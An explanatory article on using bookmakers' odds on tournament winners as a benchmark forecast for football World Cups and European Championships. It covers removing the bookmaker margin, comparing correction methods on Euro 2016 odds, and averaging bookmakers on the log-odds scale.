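# Using bookmaker winning odds as a benchmark for forecasting international football tournaments

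## What winning odds are and why they serve as a reference forecast

Before a football World Cup or European Championship starts, bookmakers offer odds on each national team winning the tournament. Anyone can convert these odds into rough probabilities of winning. Since 2008, three statisticians in Austria, Christoph Leitner, Achim Zeileis and Kurt Hornik, have done this systematically for a series of men's tournaments. Their method combines the odds of many bookmakers into a single forecast, which other forecasters can use as a benchmark for their own methods.

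### Reading a price

Decimal odds on a team are the total a bookmaker pays back per unit staked if the team wins the tournament, including the stake. On 20 May 2018, about three and a half weeks before the World Cup in Russia, the online bookmaker bwin quoted odds of 5.0 on Brazil. If Brazil won, a customer who had staked €1 would get back €5, made up of the €1 stake and €4 in winnings.

Suppose a team's true chance of winning is p and the quoted odds are O. The customer gains O − 1 with probability p and loses the stake of 1 with probability 1 − p. The bet favours neither side when p × (O − 1) = 1 − p, which simplifies to O = 1/p. Reading the formula backwards gives the raw implied probability, one divided by the quoted odds. Zeileis, in *Who Will (Most Likely) Win the 2018 FIFA World Cup?*, works it out for the bwin prices:

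| Team | Quoted odds | Winnings on a €1 stake | Raw implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.0 | €4.00 | 20.0% |
| Germany | 5.5 | €4.50 | 18.2% |
| Spain | 7.0 | €6.00 | 14.3% |
| France | 7.5 | €6.50 | 13.3% |
| Saudi Arabia | 501 | €500 | 0.2% |
| Panama | 1001 | €1,000 | 0.1% |

Exactly one team wins a World Cup, so the winning probabilities of all 32 teams should add up to 1. The probabilities implied by bwin's odds added up to 1.143. This total is the booksum, and the excess over 1 reflects the overround, the margin that the bookmaker builds into the odds.

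To see where the money goes, imagine a customer who wants to get exactly €1 back whoever wins. That takes 20 cents on Brazil, 18.2 cents on Germany, and so on down to a tenth of a cent on Panama. The whole set of bets costs €1.143 and returns €1, and bwin keeps the difference. It follows that the raw implied probabilities are too high taken together, and a forecaster has to shrink them before using them. The crudest way is to divide each one by 1.143, which takes Brazil from 20.0% to 17.5% and Germany from 18.2% to 15.9%. (Leitner, Zeileis and Hornik prefer a slightly different correction, and measure the overround a little differently too.)

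### Other odds and other markets

Winning odds are odds on which team will win the tournament. Most betting research concerns match odds, which cover the three possible results of a single game (a win for either side or a draw). The margins on match odds tend to be much smaller. Wunderlich and Memmert (2018), in *The Betting Odds Rating System*, found an average booksum of 1.064 across almost 15,000 matches between European clubs. The excess over 1 is less than half of what bwin charged on the 2018 World Cup winner. Every match also provides a result to compare with its odds, while winning odds stay open for months and have only one result per tournament.

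A traditional bookmaker sets the prices and takes the other side of every bet. On a betting exchange such as Betfair, customers bet against each other, and the exchange matches them and charges a commission on winnings, typically about 2% at Betfair. In *Betting Exchanges and Prediction Markets*, the economist Karl Whelan (2026) compared the two for England's match against Serbia in November 2025. He found that the bookmakers' margins ranged from 4.7% to 8.5%, while the exchange's was 1.6% after commission. The odds on England were broadly similar in both places. Most of the difference was in the odds on the draw and on Serbia, the outsider. Serbia's odds averaged about 10.25 across bookmakers and were 13.7 on the exchange.

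Prediction markets work like exchanges but quote prices in cents. A buyer might pay 20 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if Brazil wins. This is the same bet as odds of 5.0, and the price can be read directly as a 20% probability. These markets have grown large, and one of them, the American firm Kalshi, handled $1.9 billion in trades on the winner of the 2026 World Cup alone (Covers, *Kalshi Handled $1.9 Billion in Trades on Spain’s World Cup Win*, 2026).

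Exchange prices and bookmaker prices reflect different people's opinions. In Whelan's simplest model of an exchange, where everyone can bet the same amount, the price settles at the traders' median belief. A bookmaker sets its initial price using its own judgement, then adjusts it in response to what customers do. Researchers have pooled the two kinds of price. The 26 sources behind the Austrian group's 2018 forecast included exchanges such as Smarkets and Betdaq.

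### Groups, knockout rounds and the draw

A tournament has two stages. Teams first play in groups, usually of four, and meet each other team in their group once. The best teams in each group then enter a knockout stage, where the loser of each match is eliminated. The 2018 World Cup had eight groups, the top two teams from each advanced, and the champion played seven matches. The 2026 World Cup had 48 teams in 12 groups. According to FIFA, football's world governing body, the top two from each group and the eight best third-placed teams advanced to a round of 32, so the finalists played eight matches.

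The tournament draw decides which teams share a group and, because the schedule is fixed, which opponents they can meet later. The draw is only partly random. For 2026, FIFA (2025) sorted the teams into four pots, largely by world ranking, and drew one team from each pot into every group. It also placed the two highest-ranked teams, Spain and Argentina, on opposite paths so that they could not meet before the final if both won their groups.

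A team's chance of winning the title depends on its strength and on its route through the tournament, which is partly luck, so two equally good teams can have quite different winning odds. At the 2016 European Championship, the draw put France, the hosts and favourites, in a group with Romania and Albania, two of the weakest teams in the field by the bookmakers' odds. The draw also made France and Germany, the two strongest teams, more likely to meet in the semi-final (7.8%) than in the final (4.2%), as Zeileis, Leitner and Hornik (2016) calculated in *Predictive Bookmaker Consensus Model for the UEFA Euro 2016*.

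### What a benchmark is for

To show that a new method for forecasting a World Cup adds information, its inventor needs to beat a benchmark, which is a public forecast fixed before the event. A useful benchmark already contains most of what an informed person could find out. Giving each of 32 teams a probability of 1/32 is a weak benchmark, because a forecaster could beat it just by knowing that Brazil is better than Panama.

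Betting odds have long been used as a reference forecast, and Wunderlich and Memmert describe them as the routine standard for testing mathematical models of sport. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) compared match odds with forecasts from four AI language models for all 104 matches of the tournament. The two most accurate models picked the right result in 68% of matches, the same share as the betting favourite. On the Brier score, a measure of squared error for which lower is better, the market scored 0.469 and the best model 0.471, a gap too small to establish that the market was better. The models' probabilities also followed the market's almost exactly, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Without the odds for comparison, nobody could have told whether the models' forecasts reflected insight into football or restated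 the market price.

The obvious alternatives to odds for forecasting the tournament winner are ratings computed from past results. An Elo rating, a system devised for chess, is a running total of points that rises or falls after each match according to how far the result departed from what the two teams' ratings predicted. Until 2018, the FIFA ranking averaged the points a team had earned over four years, weighted by the importance of the match, the strength of the opponent and the region. FIFA then switched to an Elo-type formula. In an example from FIFA, a team on 1300 points that beats a team on 1500 in a continental qualifier gains 17 points, and the loser drops 17.

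Prediction is only one purpose of such rankings. They also have to be simple and fair, and Wunderlich and Memmert point out that the designers of rankings usually aim to reward success, not to estimate future performance. For example, a team that loses a knockout match at a major tournament loses no points under FIFA's formula, because FIFA wanted to protect teams that had got that far. The ranking therefore leaves out evidence about the team's strength.

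### The case for odds

The argument for using winning odds instead has several steps, and each one rests on an assumption.

Bookmakers have a financial reason to forecast well because, as Zeileis and colleagues observe, they lose money if they set poor odds. If the odds on a team are too generous, well-informed customers take them; if they are too low, customers can bet elsewhere. Volunteers in forecasting experiments and newspaper tipsters face no such penalty. In one study that Wunderlich and Memmert cite, newspaper tipsters did worse than a rule of always picking the home team. This reasoning assumes that the most profitable odds are also the most accurate, apart from the bookmaker's margin. Zeileis made the same assumption when he said, in the University of Innsbruck's *Most Likely EURO 2012 Final*, that bookmakers set odds both to predict results as well as possible and to secure a profit.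 Those aims could conflict, for instance if a country's supporters backed their team at any price.

Odds can also adjust to news about upcoming matches within seconds, whereas an Elo rating stays the same until the next match, even if a team's best striker breaks a leg in training. Whelan gives the example of a betting exchange when England's team sheet comes out without Harry Kane and Declan Rice. Bettors would quickly take the available odds on Serbia, and the best remaining price might drop from 14 to 12. Using odds this way assumes that prices reflect the news by the time the statistician records them. The odds behind the 2018 forecast date from 20 May, 25 days before the opening match, so they could not reflect anything that happened in the final weeks of preparation.

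A single price can also reflect many factors at once. Zeileis lists the teams' abilities, injuries, home advantage and the draw. Odds can reflect the outcome of the draw only after it has taken place, and Kalshi's market on the 2026 winner opened in May 2025, about seven months before the groups were known. Once the draw is public, bookmakers are assumed to give it and the other factors the right weight, but outsiders cannot check this directly. *On Elo based prediction models for the FIFA Worldcup 2018* (2018) objects that bookmakers keep their models secret and use information that is not public, and it relies instead on historical results, where each factor's contribution is visible. That is a good reason not to use odds to explain why teams win. It is a weaker objection to using them as a benchmark, because a benchmark can be hard to beat, as it needs to be, without being transparent.

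To recover the bookmakers' estimates of each team's chances from the odds, the statistician has to make two assumptions. The first is about how each bookmaker spreads its margin over the teams, usually that the proportion is the same for favourites and outsiders. The second is that an average over many bookmakers is better than any one of them, which holds only to the extent that they do not all copy the same mistakes.

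### Where the method came from

Leitner, Zeileis and Hornik first applied this argument before the 2008 European Championship, in *Who is Going to Win the EURO 2008?* (2008). They collected the winning odds on all 16 teams from 45 international bookmakers and offered the result as an alternative to forecasts from historical data, such as the Elo and FIFA ratings. Germany was the favourite, with an 18.7% chance of winning. They treated the averaged odds as a measure of each team's strength, which ignores the effect of the tournament draw. *Predicting the Winner of the EURO 2008* (Leitner, Zeileis and Hornik, 2008), a second report published that October, addressed this by separating a team's strength from the effects of the schedule.

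Later work cites the version by Leitner, Zeileis and Hornik (2010), *Forecasting sports tournaments by ratings of (prob)abilities*. To compare the methods, they simulated the tournament from Elo and FIFA ratings to get winning probabilities, and ran the simulation in reverse from the odds to get team strengths. The odds did better than both ratings for that one tournament.

Much of the information in the odds is also available from past results. For the 2016 European Championship, Zeileis and colleagues found that the team strengths they inferred from odds had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the Elo ratings and 0.653 with the FIFA ranking. Any advantage the odds have over Elo therefore has to come from the teams that the two rank differently. In 2016, the odds implied that Wales was stronger than its Elo rating suggested, and that Portugal and Ukraine were weaker.

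The method has outlived its first tournament by a good many years. *Modeling and Prediction of the UEFA EURO 2024* (2024) still uses it, with odds from 28 bookmakers, to produce team strengths that then go into larger statistical models. The conversion from prices to strengths has three steps:

1. Remove each bookmaker's margin, so that the probabilities of all teams add up to 1. For the 2018 World Cup the median overround across the 26 sources was 15.2%.
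2. Average the sources for each team on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and convert the average back into a probability. Brazil's average log-odds in 2018 were −1.617, a winning probability of 16.6%.
3. Search for team strengths that reproduce those probabilities when a computer plays out the tournament many times with the actual draw. In 2018 this put Brazil just ahead of Germany, with a 50.6% chance of winning a match between the two.

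## Removing the bookmaker's margin

Statisticians use several methods to reduce the sum of the raw implied probabilities (q) to 1. The methods differ in how much they subtract from favourites and from outsiders. This section uses bwin's odds from before the 2016 European Championship as an example, because Zeileis and colleagues list them for all 24 teams. The odds ranged from 4.30 on Germany and 4.33 on France to 501 on Albania. The values of q add up to 1.144, so a correction has to remove a total of 14.4 percentage points.

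The booksum gives the total margin to remove, but not how bwin spread it over the teams. Each team could have a different margin, so there are 24 unknowns and only one equation, which is that the true probabilities add up to 1. The eight teams with the shortest odds, from Germany down to Croatia, have raw implied probabilities totalling 96.5%, and the other 16 teams have 18.0%. If bwin put no margin on the top eight, the other 16 have a 3.5% chance between them of producing the champion. If it inflated all 24 probabilities by the same factor, they have a 15.7% chance. The odds would be the same in both cases. A forecaster therefore has to assume how the margin is spread, and each method makes a different assumption.

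### Proportional scaling

The simplest method, already applied to the 2018 odds, divides every q by the booksum, B:

p = q/B

Dividing each team's implied probability by B, the sum of these probabilities across all teams, lowers France's from 23.1% to 20.2%. This assumes that all the bets are equally bad value. A customer who stakes €1 on a team gets back p × quoted odds on average, where p is the team's adjusted probability. This equals 1/B for every team, or 87.4 cents at bwin, and the bookmaker keeps the other 12.6 cents.

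Whelan, in *Calculating the Bookmaker's Profit Margin*, points out that dividing by the booksum gives exactly the probabilities the bookmaker used, provided the margin is the same on every outcome. This method is also the usual choice in research. For example, Vovk and Zhdanov (2018), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, used it to turn eight bookmakers' odds on 6,473 English matches into forecasts.

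In many betting markets, people who back outsiders lose a larger share of their money than people who back favourites, a pattern known as the favourite–longshot bias. Where this bias exists, proportional scaling leaves the favourites' probabilities too low and the outsiders' too high.

### The consensus correction

Leitner, Zeileis and Hornik apply the margin only to the winnings. A bookmaker has to return the stake on a winning bet in any case, so they assume that the margin comes out of the rest. If a team wins with probability p, the fair net winnings on a stake of 1 are (1 − p)/p. The bookmaker multiplies these by the payout share δ, which is below 1, and then adds the stake:

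quoted odds = δ × (1 − p)/p + 1

Solving for p gives:

p = δ/(δ + quoted odds − 1)

The method assumes that each bookmaker uses the same δ for every team. That leaves one unknown per bookmaker, which a computer can find by trying values until the probabilities add up to 1. For the bwin odds, the total is 0.984 when δ is 0.84, 1.014 when it is 0.87, and 1 when it is 0.856. France's probability is then 0.856/(0.856 + 3.33), or 20.4%.

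The correction is simpler on the log-odds scale. Since q is one divided by the quoted odds, the quoted odds minus 1 equal (1 − q)/q. Substituting this into the first formula and inverting both sides gives:

p/(1 − p) = δ × q/(1 − q)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

logit(p) = logit(q) + log δ

Every team's log-odds therefore fall by 0.155, since the logarithm of 0.856 is −0.155. France goes from −1.203 to −1.358 and Albania from −6.215 to −6.370. Lindstrøm's R package *implied* includes the same correction under the name "odds ratio method". The odds ratio is q/(1 − q) divided by p/(1 − p), which equals 1/δ for every team.

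Zeileis and colleagues describe δ as the proportion of the bets that the bookmaker pays out, which is slightly inaccurate for favourites. Multiplying the quoted odds by p shows that a €1 bet returns δ + (1 − δ)p on average, so the customer's expected loss is (1 − δ)(1 − p), or 11.5 cents on France and 14.4 cents on Albania. A constant δ therefore builds in a mild favourite–longshot bias.

The effect is so mild that the results nearly match those of proportional scaling. To see why, write the consensus formula in terms of q:

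p = δq/(1 − (1 − δ)q)

When q is small, the denominator is close to 1 and p is close to δq, which is proportional scaling with δ in place of 1/B. At bwin the denominator is 0.9997 for Albania and 0.967 even for Germany. Among the 24 teams, the two methods differ most for Germany, by 0.27 percentage points. A team at odds of 2.0 would have a denominator of 0.93, so the choice of method would matter more in a tournament with one overwhelming favourite.

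### The power method

The power method raises every raw implied probability to the same power:

p = q^k

A computer again searches for the value of k that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because q is less than 1, raising it to a power above 1 makes it smaller, and the smaller q is, the larger the share it loses. For the bwin odds, k is 1.059. This lowers France's probability to 21.2%, which is 91.7% of its raw implied probability, and Albania's to 0.14%, which is only 69.2% of its raw value.

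This method assumes that the favourite–longshot bias follows a straight line when the logarithm of p is plotted against the logarithm of q. It is convenient and has one adjustable number, but unlike the consensus correction, it does not explain how a bookmaker would arrive at such odds.

### Shin's model of informed bettors

In papers on horse racing in the early 1990s, the economist Hyun Song Shin modelled how bookmakers set their odds. In his model, the bookmaker knows every runner's true chance of winning, but a fraction z of the money comes from insiders who already know the winner. The bookmaker cannot tell insiders from other customers. Each of the other customers is certain that one particular runner will win, and the share of them backing each runner equals its true chance.

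Insiders cost the bookmaker the most when a long shot wins. Applied to the bwin odds, the model estimates the insiders' share of all stakes, z, at 0.73% and Albania's chance of winning the tournament at 0.045%. If Albania won, insiders would hold 94% of the winning stakes, and the bookmaker would owe €501 for every euro staked on Albania. If France won, the insiders' share would be only 3%. A bookmaker facing this risk protects itself by shortening the odds on long shots.

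Whelan (2024), in *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting*, goes through the derivation. The bookmaker chooses its odds to maximise expected profit, subject to a ceiling on the booksum, and the best choice makes q proportional to √(zp + (1 − z)p²). If there are no insiders, z is 0, q is proportional to p and the model reduces to proportional scaling. With insiders, the zp term dominates for outsiders, so their q shrinks only with the square root of their true chance. To get back from q to p, the model needs one more assumption, that the bookmaker expects to make no profit. Then:

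p = [√(z² + 4(1 − z)q²/B) − z] / [2(1 − z)]

The value of z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Whelan argues that the model does not fit modern betting, because it assumes that customers ignore the odds when real customers respond to them. The zero-profit assumption is also wrong, because the betting company Flutter reported keeping 10.7% of the money staked with its UK and Irish sportsbook in 2022, and 11.8% in 2023. When bookmakers do make a profit, the formula indicates insiders even if there are none. For an even contest between two players with no insiders and a booksum of 1.05, it gives z = 5%.

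The same happens in a larger field. For N equally good teams and no insiders, the formula gives z = (B − 1)/(N − 1), which is 0.63% for 24 teams and bwin's booksum. The actual odds give 0.73%, which is barely higher, so it is not evidence that anyone knew who would win Euro 2016. Like the power method, the formula could still be a good correction, depending on how well its probabilities match results.

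### All 24 teams at Euro 2016

The table applies the four methods to bwin's odds. Where several teams had the same odds, the percentages are for each of them.

| Team | Quoted odds | Raw (%) | Proportional (%) | Consensus (%) | Power (%) | Shin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4.30 | 23.26 | 20.32 | 20.60 | 21.33 | 21.46 |
| France | 4.33 | 23.09 | 20.18 | 20.45 | 21.18 | 21.30 |
| Spain | 6.5 | 15.38 | 13.44 | 13.47 | 13.77 | 14.07 |
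| England | 9 | 11.11 | 9.71 | 9.67 | 9.76 | 10.06 |
| Belgium | 12 | 8.33 | 7.28 | 7.22 | 7.19 | 7.46 |
| Italy | 15 | 6.67 | 5.83 | 5.76 | 5.68 | 5.90 |
| Portugal | 21 | 4.76 | 4.16 | 4.10 | 3.98 | 4.12 |
| Croatia | 26 | 3.85 | 3.36 | 3.31 | 3.17 | 3.26 |
| Austria | 34 | 2.94 | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.39 | 2.42 |
| Poland | 51 | 1.96 | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.55 | 1.51 |
| Switzerland, Russia, Wales | 67 | 1.49 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
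| Turkey, Czech Republic, Iceland | 81 | 1.23 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Ukraine, Sweden | 101 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Ireland, Slovakia, Romania | 151 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Hungary | 251 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Northern Ireland | 301 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Albania | 501 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The choice of method makes little difference to the favourites' chances of winning but a large difference to those of the weakest teams. France's chance is between 20.2% and 21.3%, depending on the method, while Albania's is almost four times as high under proportional scaling as under Shin's model. The 16 teams from Austria down have a combined chance of 15.7% under proportional scaling, 15.4% under the consensus correction, 13.9% under the power method and 12.4% under Shin's model.

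The methods differ more strikingly in the returns they imply. On average, a €1 bet on Albania returns 87 cents under proportional scaling, 86 under the consensus correction, 69 under the power method and 23 under Shin's model. Shin's model therefore implies that the bookmaker keeps 77 cents of every euro staked on Albania, ten times its rate on France. This is possible, since few people shop around for the best odds on Albania to win a European Championship, but it is a strong claim to base on a model of insider betting.

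### How large the margins are

The consensus papers measure the overround as 1 − δ. Zeileis and colleagues found a median overround of 15.1% across 19 bookmakers for the 2016 European Championship, and Zeileis found 15.2% for the 2018 World Cup. *Modeling and Prediction of the UEFA EURO 2024* gives 16.8% for the 2024 European Championship.

Other authors subtract 1 from the booksum, B. Both calculations happen to give 14.4% for bwin in 2016, but they can differ. If all bets are equally bad value, the bookmaker keeps a share of stakes equal to 1 − 1/B, which is 12.6% for bwin. Whelan, in *How to Calculate the Bookmaker's Profit Margin*, complains that many online calculators confuse this share with B − 1. Using 1 − 1/B, a booksum of 1.1 means a margin of 9.1%, and a booksum of 1.5 means 33%.

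A large margin might make the probabilities less reliable as well as harder to extract. Vovk and Zhdanov found that most booksums for their English matches from 2005 to 2008 were between 1.05 and 1.15. One of their eight bookmakers forecast clearly worse than the rest, and its booksums averaged about 1.13. They suggest that this is because a bookmaker with a wide margin has less need to be accurate, and because a wider margin makes it harder to work out the probabilities behind the odds precisely. Both reasons would apply to winning odds, whose margins are typically at least as wide.

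This pattern came from only one bookmaker, and a much larger study does not support it. In *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026) calculated the average booksum and forecasting accuracy of five bookmakers in each season from 2012 to 2024. Higher booksums were associated with slightly worse forecasts, but the correlations were only 0.07 to 0.11, depending on the correction method, and none was statistically significant.

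### Tests on matches and races

Researchers need many results to determine which correction method forecasts best, so they have tested the methods on individual matches and races. Koning and Zijm (2022) summarise the earlier work in *Betting market efficiency and prediction in binary choice models*. Štrumbelj (2014) reported that Shin's model predicted football results better than proportional scaling. Clarke, Kovalchik and Ingram (2017) compared the four most popular methods on tennis, horse racing and greyhound racing, and also found Shin's model more accurate than proportional scaling.

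The choice of method for removing the margin can affect research findings. Economists use odds to measure how uncertain a match result is, for example when they study whether close contests draw larger crowds. Štrumbelj (2016), in *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds*, found that switching between proportional scaling, Shin's model and regression could lead to contradictory conclusions in such work.

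Koning and Zijm ran their own test on the bookmaker bet365's home-win odds, using 6,840 matches each from England's Premier League and Spain's La Liga. They fitted a curve relating the implied probability of a home win to how often the home team won. If the probabilities are right, home teams with a 60% chance should win 60% of the time, and the same should hold at every other probability. They rejected a method of removing the margin only if a mismatch that large would arise by chance no more than 1% of the time.

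In England, both methods passed the simpler versions of the test. When Koning and Zijm also allowed for recent form and whether the match was at a weekend, proportional scaling failed (p = 0.007) and Shin's model passed (p = 0.035). This is modest evidence for Shin's model, since the two p-values are not far apart despite falling on either side of the threshold. In Spain, proportional scaling failed even the simplest version. Shin's model passed that version but failed when the test allowed a more flexible curve (p = 0.003), because favourites won even more often than the model predicted.

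Goto and colleagues made the largest comparison, using 90,014 football matches. They scored each method by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, averaged over all matches. Lower is better, and giving each of the three results a probability of one third would score 1.099. They tested the standard version of Shin's model, described above, and a 2025 version that calculates a separate z for each outcome. They also tested a method of their own.

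| Bookmaker | Proportional | Shin, standard | Shin, separate z | Power | Goto and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet365 | 1.00372 | 1.00336 | 1.00362 | 1.00334 | 1.00341 |
| Bet&Win (bwin) | 1.00417 | 1.00356 | 1.00368 | 1.00350 | 1.00349 |
| Interwetten | 1.00575 | 1.00477 | 1.00479 | 1.00455 | 1.00449 |
| Pinnacle | 1.00449 | 1.00432 | 1.00430 | 1.00431 | 1.00428 |
| William Hill | 1.00425 | 1.00360 | 1.00404 | 1.00349 | 1.00359 |

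Proportional scaling came last for all five bookmakers. The paper's own method was significantly better than all the others for three of them, but the power method beat it for Bet365 and William Hill. These differences are so small that it takes tens of thousands of matches to detect them. The largest in the table, at Interwetten, raises the typical probability given to the actual result (the geometric mean) from 36.58% to 36.62%.

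The table does not include the consensus correction. Based on the Euro 2016 odds, it would probably behave much like proportional scaling, with a small adjustment in the right direction.

Goto and colleagues also measured the bias directly. They raised each q to a power, as in the power method, but then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, so they could choose the power that best fitted past results. A power of 1 would have meant that proportional scaling was right. The best-fitting powers ranged from 1.06 at Pinnacle to 1.15 at Interwetten. Before rescaling, the probabilities added up to between 0.95 and 0.98 on average, so the best-fitting power was generally higher than the one the power method would choose. Even the power method therefore seems to correct too little for match odds.

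Every method that corrects for the bias predicted too few draws in these matches, while proportional scaling got the number about right. A likely explanation, which Goto and colleagues offer as a hypothesis, is that draws usually have long odds but are less affected by the bias. A method that treats all long odds alike would therefore reduce the probability of a draw too much.

In *Estimating the Implied Probabilities in the Tennis Betting Market*, Candila and Scognamillo propose another method, designed for matches with heavy underdogs. They found that it forecast better than its rivals, but they compared the methods on the same data they used to fit theirs, so the result is weaker evidence than a test on new matches would be.

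### From three outcomes to 48 teams

Proportional scaling probably overestimates outsiders' chances slightly in winning odds too. It does so across football, tennis, horse racing and greyhound racing, and races have more competitors than matches. But the ranking of the other methods is a poor guide for winning odds, because it comes from small differences on very different odds. A football match has three possible results, most of them with a reasonable chance, whereas 15 of the 24 teams at Euro 2016 had raw implied probabilities below 2%.

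The new method of Goto and colleagues performed well on matches but works badly on tournament odds. It lowers each q by the same number of standard errors, taking the standard error to be √(1 − q). This is almost exactly 1 for outsiders, so the method subtracts nearly the same amount from each of them, about 0.62 percentage points on the bwin odds. Hungary, Northern Ireland and Albania had less than that, so their probabilities come out negative. In such cases the method reverts to proportional scaling. This happened less than 0.1% of the time in Goto and colleagues' football matches, but it already happens with 24 teams, and a 48-team World Cup has even more outsiders.

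Fitted powers are also hard to transfer between markets. The best-fitting power for Bet&Win's match odds was 1.12. Applying it to the same firm's Euro 2016 winning odds would give France a 22.2% chance, higher than the estimate from any of the four methods in the first table. Nobody knows whether the bias in winning odds is that strong. The bias can differ even between two markets on the same matches. *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds*, by Hegarty and Whelan, found that ordinary odds on a home win, draw or away win had a strong favourite–longshot bias, but that odds in the Asian handicap market, where the weaker team starts with an advantage in goals, gave efficient forecasts. The methods' trouble with draws is irrelevant here because a tournament cannot end in a draw.

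Testing the corrections directly on winning odds is impractical because each tournament has only one winner. Even if the power method's probabilities for Euro 2016 were exactly right, it would take more than 4,000 such tournaments for its expected advantage over proportional scaling, measured by log loss, to reach two standard errors. The constant δ in the consensus papers is therefore a reasonable convention that cannot be confirmed or refuted using winning odds alone.

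The effect of the choice of method on a benchmark depends on which team wins. Portugal won Euro 2016, and their probability of winning was between 3.98% and 4.16% under the four methods, so the log loss of the bwin forecast is between 3.18 and 3.22. If Albania had won, it would have been 6.35 under proportional scaling and 7.70 under Shin's model. A rival forecast with a log loss between those two values would then have beaten the odds under Shin's model but not under proportional scaling.

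## Averaging bookmakers on the log-odds scale

Even after the margin correction, bookmakers disagree about a team's chances. In late May 2016, Paddy Power quoted odds of 15 on Portugal to win the European Championship, while five other bookmakers quoted 23. With the margins removed, Paddy Power's odds implied a 5.8% chance for Portugal, and the other five bookmakers' odds implied a little under 4%. The consensus model combines the bookmakers' estimates into one probability per team.

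### The model and its estimate

Zeileis writes the 2018 version of the model as:

logit(p for team i at bookmaker b) = logit(consensus p for team i) + deviation

The deviations average zero for each team. The least-squares estimate of the consensus, which minimizes the sum of squared deviations, is the mean of the bookmakers' log-odds. If that mean is L, the consensus probability is 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

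For France in 2016, the raw log-odds at the 19 bookmakers average −1.136. The margin correction lowers them by an average of 0.162, to the −1.298 that Zeileis and colleagues report. This corresponds to a winning probability of 21.5%.

Averaging log-odds is the same as taking a geometric mean of odds. Here "odds" has its statistical meaning, p/(1 − p), so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the numbers themselves, and dividing the sum by n corresponds to taking the nth root:

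consensus odds = (odds at bookmaker 1 × … × odds at bookmaker n)^(1/n)

### Why not average the probabilities?

The choice of averaging scale makes almost no difference for favourites. *Home Victory for Brazil in the 2014 FIFA World Cup* (Zeileis, Leitner and Hornik, 2014) lists odds from 22 bookmakers, including two with very different prices, Ball2win (booksum 1.395) and BetVictor (booksum 1.082). The table shows the average of these two on each scale, after applying the consensus correction to each bookmaker.

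| Team | Ball2win odds | BetVictor odds | Ball2win probability | BetVictor probability | Mean of probabilities | From mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 3.45 | 4.00 | 21.8% | 23.3% | 22.57% | 22.56% |
| Honduras | 200 | 4001 | 0.342% | 0.023% | 0.182% | 0.088% |

For Honduras, the mean of the two bookmakers' probabilities is about half of Ball2win's figure, and it would hardly have changed if BetVictor had quoted 40,001 instead of 4001. Averaging the log-odds gives both prices equal influence on a proportional scale. Across all 22 bookmakers, including Ball2win raises Honduras's log-odds consensus from 0.044% to 0.049%. With averaged probabilities, it would rise from about 0.048% to about 0.061%. Ball2win quoted exactly 200 on each of the eight weakest teams, so 200 was probably its maximum price and not a considered view of Honduras.

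Log-odds averaging also handles news consistently. If an injury halves a team's odds of winning, the result is the same whether every bookmaker halves its odds before averaging or the statistician halves the consensus odds afterwards. This property is called external Bayesianity. Averaging probabilities does not have it, and *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes log-odds averaging as the most natural method that does.

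However, the method can give a lot of weight to an extreme forecast. In an example from the same paper, forecasts of 0.1% and 50% combine to about 3%, whereas their plain mean is 25%. If the 0.1% is a mistake, the combined forecast is badly wrong.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes a case for the plain mean, using the example of two experts who put an event at 10% and 1% and a listener who doesn't know which to trust. Log-odds averaging gives 3.2%. But if one expert is right, and it is equally likely to be either, the probability is half of 10% plus half of 1%, or 5.5%. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) agree that the plain mean is correct in that situation, but show that log-odds averaging is exact in others, such as when the reports repeat the same evidence.

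Bookmakers seem closer to the second case. They mostly see the same results, squads and injury news, and nobody supposes that only one of the 22 has the true probabilities. That favours averaging on the log-odds scale, but it does not prove that the consensus is right about Honduras.

### Probabilities that do not quite add up to 1

Each bookmaker's corrected probabilities add up to 1, so their plain means do too. The consensus probabilities, which are averaged on the log-odds scale, add up to slightly less than 1. The log-odds published for Euro 2016 and the 2014 World Cup convert back to probabilities that total 0.996 for each tournament.

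The log-odds curve is concave below 50%, so averaging log-odds there gives a lower result than averaging the probabilities. Every team in both tournaments was well below 50%, so disagreement between bookmakers about any team pulls the total below 1.

The easiest way to make the probabilities sum to 100% is to divide each one by their total. In 2016 that would have raised Germany from 20.1% to 20.2%, but the published figures do not include this adjustment. Another option is the logarithmic pool, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) defines for all outcomes together. It takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results to sum to 100%. In the paper's example, one forecaster gives three outcomes 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. The pool is 75%, 15% and 10%. The consensus model instead treats each outcome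 as a separate yes-or-no question. On the same numbers it gives 68.0%, 14.7% and 9.3%, which total 91.9%. Rescaling changes these to 74.0%, 16.0% and 10.1%.

When forecasters disagree this much, their averaged probabilities need to be rescaled to sum to one. For bookmakers, rescaling makes little difference, and the next step of the method largely does this anyway because every simulated tournament has exactly one winner.

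### From mixed effects to plain means

The earliest versions were more complex. In their first report on Euro 2008, Leitner and colleagues modelled the log-odds with a random effect for each team and a fixed effect for each of 45 bookmakers. A random effect treats the teams' values as draws from a common distribution, which pulls each estimate towards the overall average, but only very slightly when there are 45 prices per team. The bookmaker effect captures a bookmaker's tendency to quote higher or lower log-odds on all teams, including any shift due to its margin, since the consensus correction shifts all of a bookmaker's log-odds by the same amount.

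In October 2008, Leitner and colleagues added a fixed effect for each team's preliminary group. Germany's winning probability was 17.6% in that version, down from 18.7% in the first.

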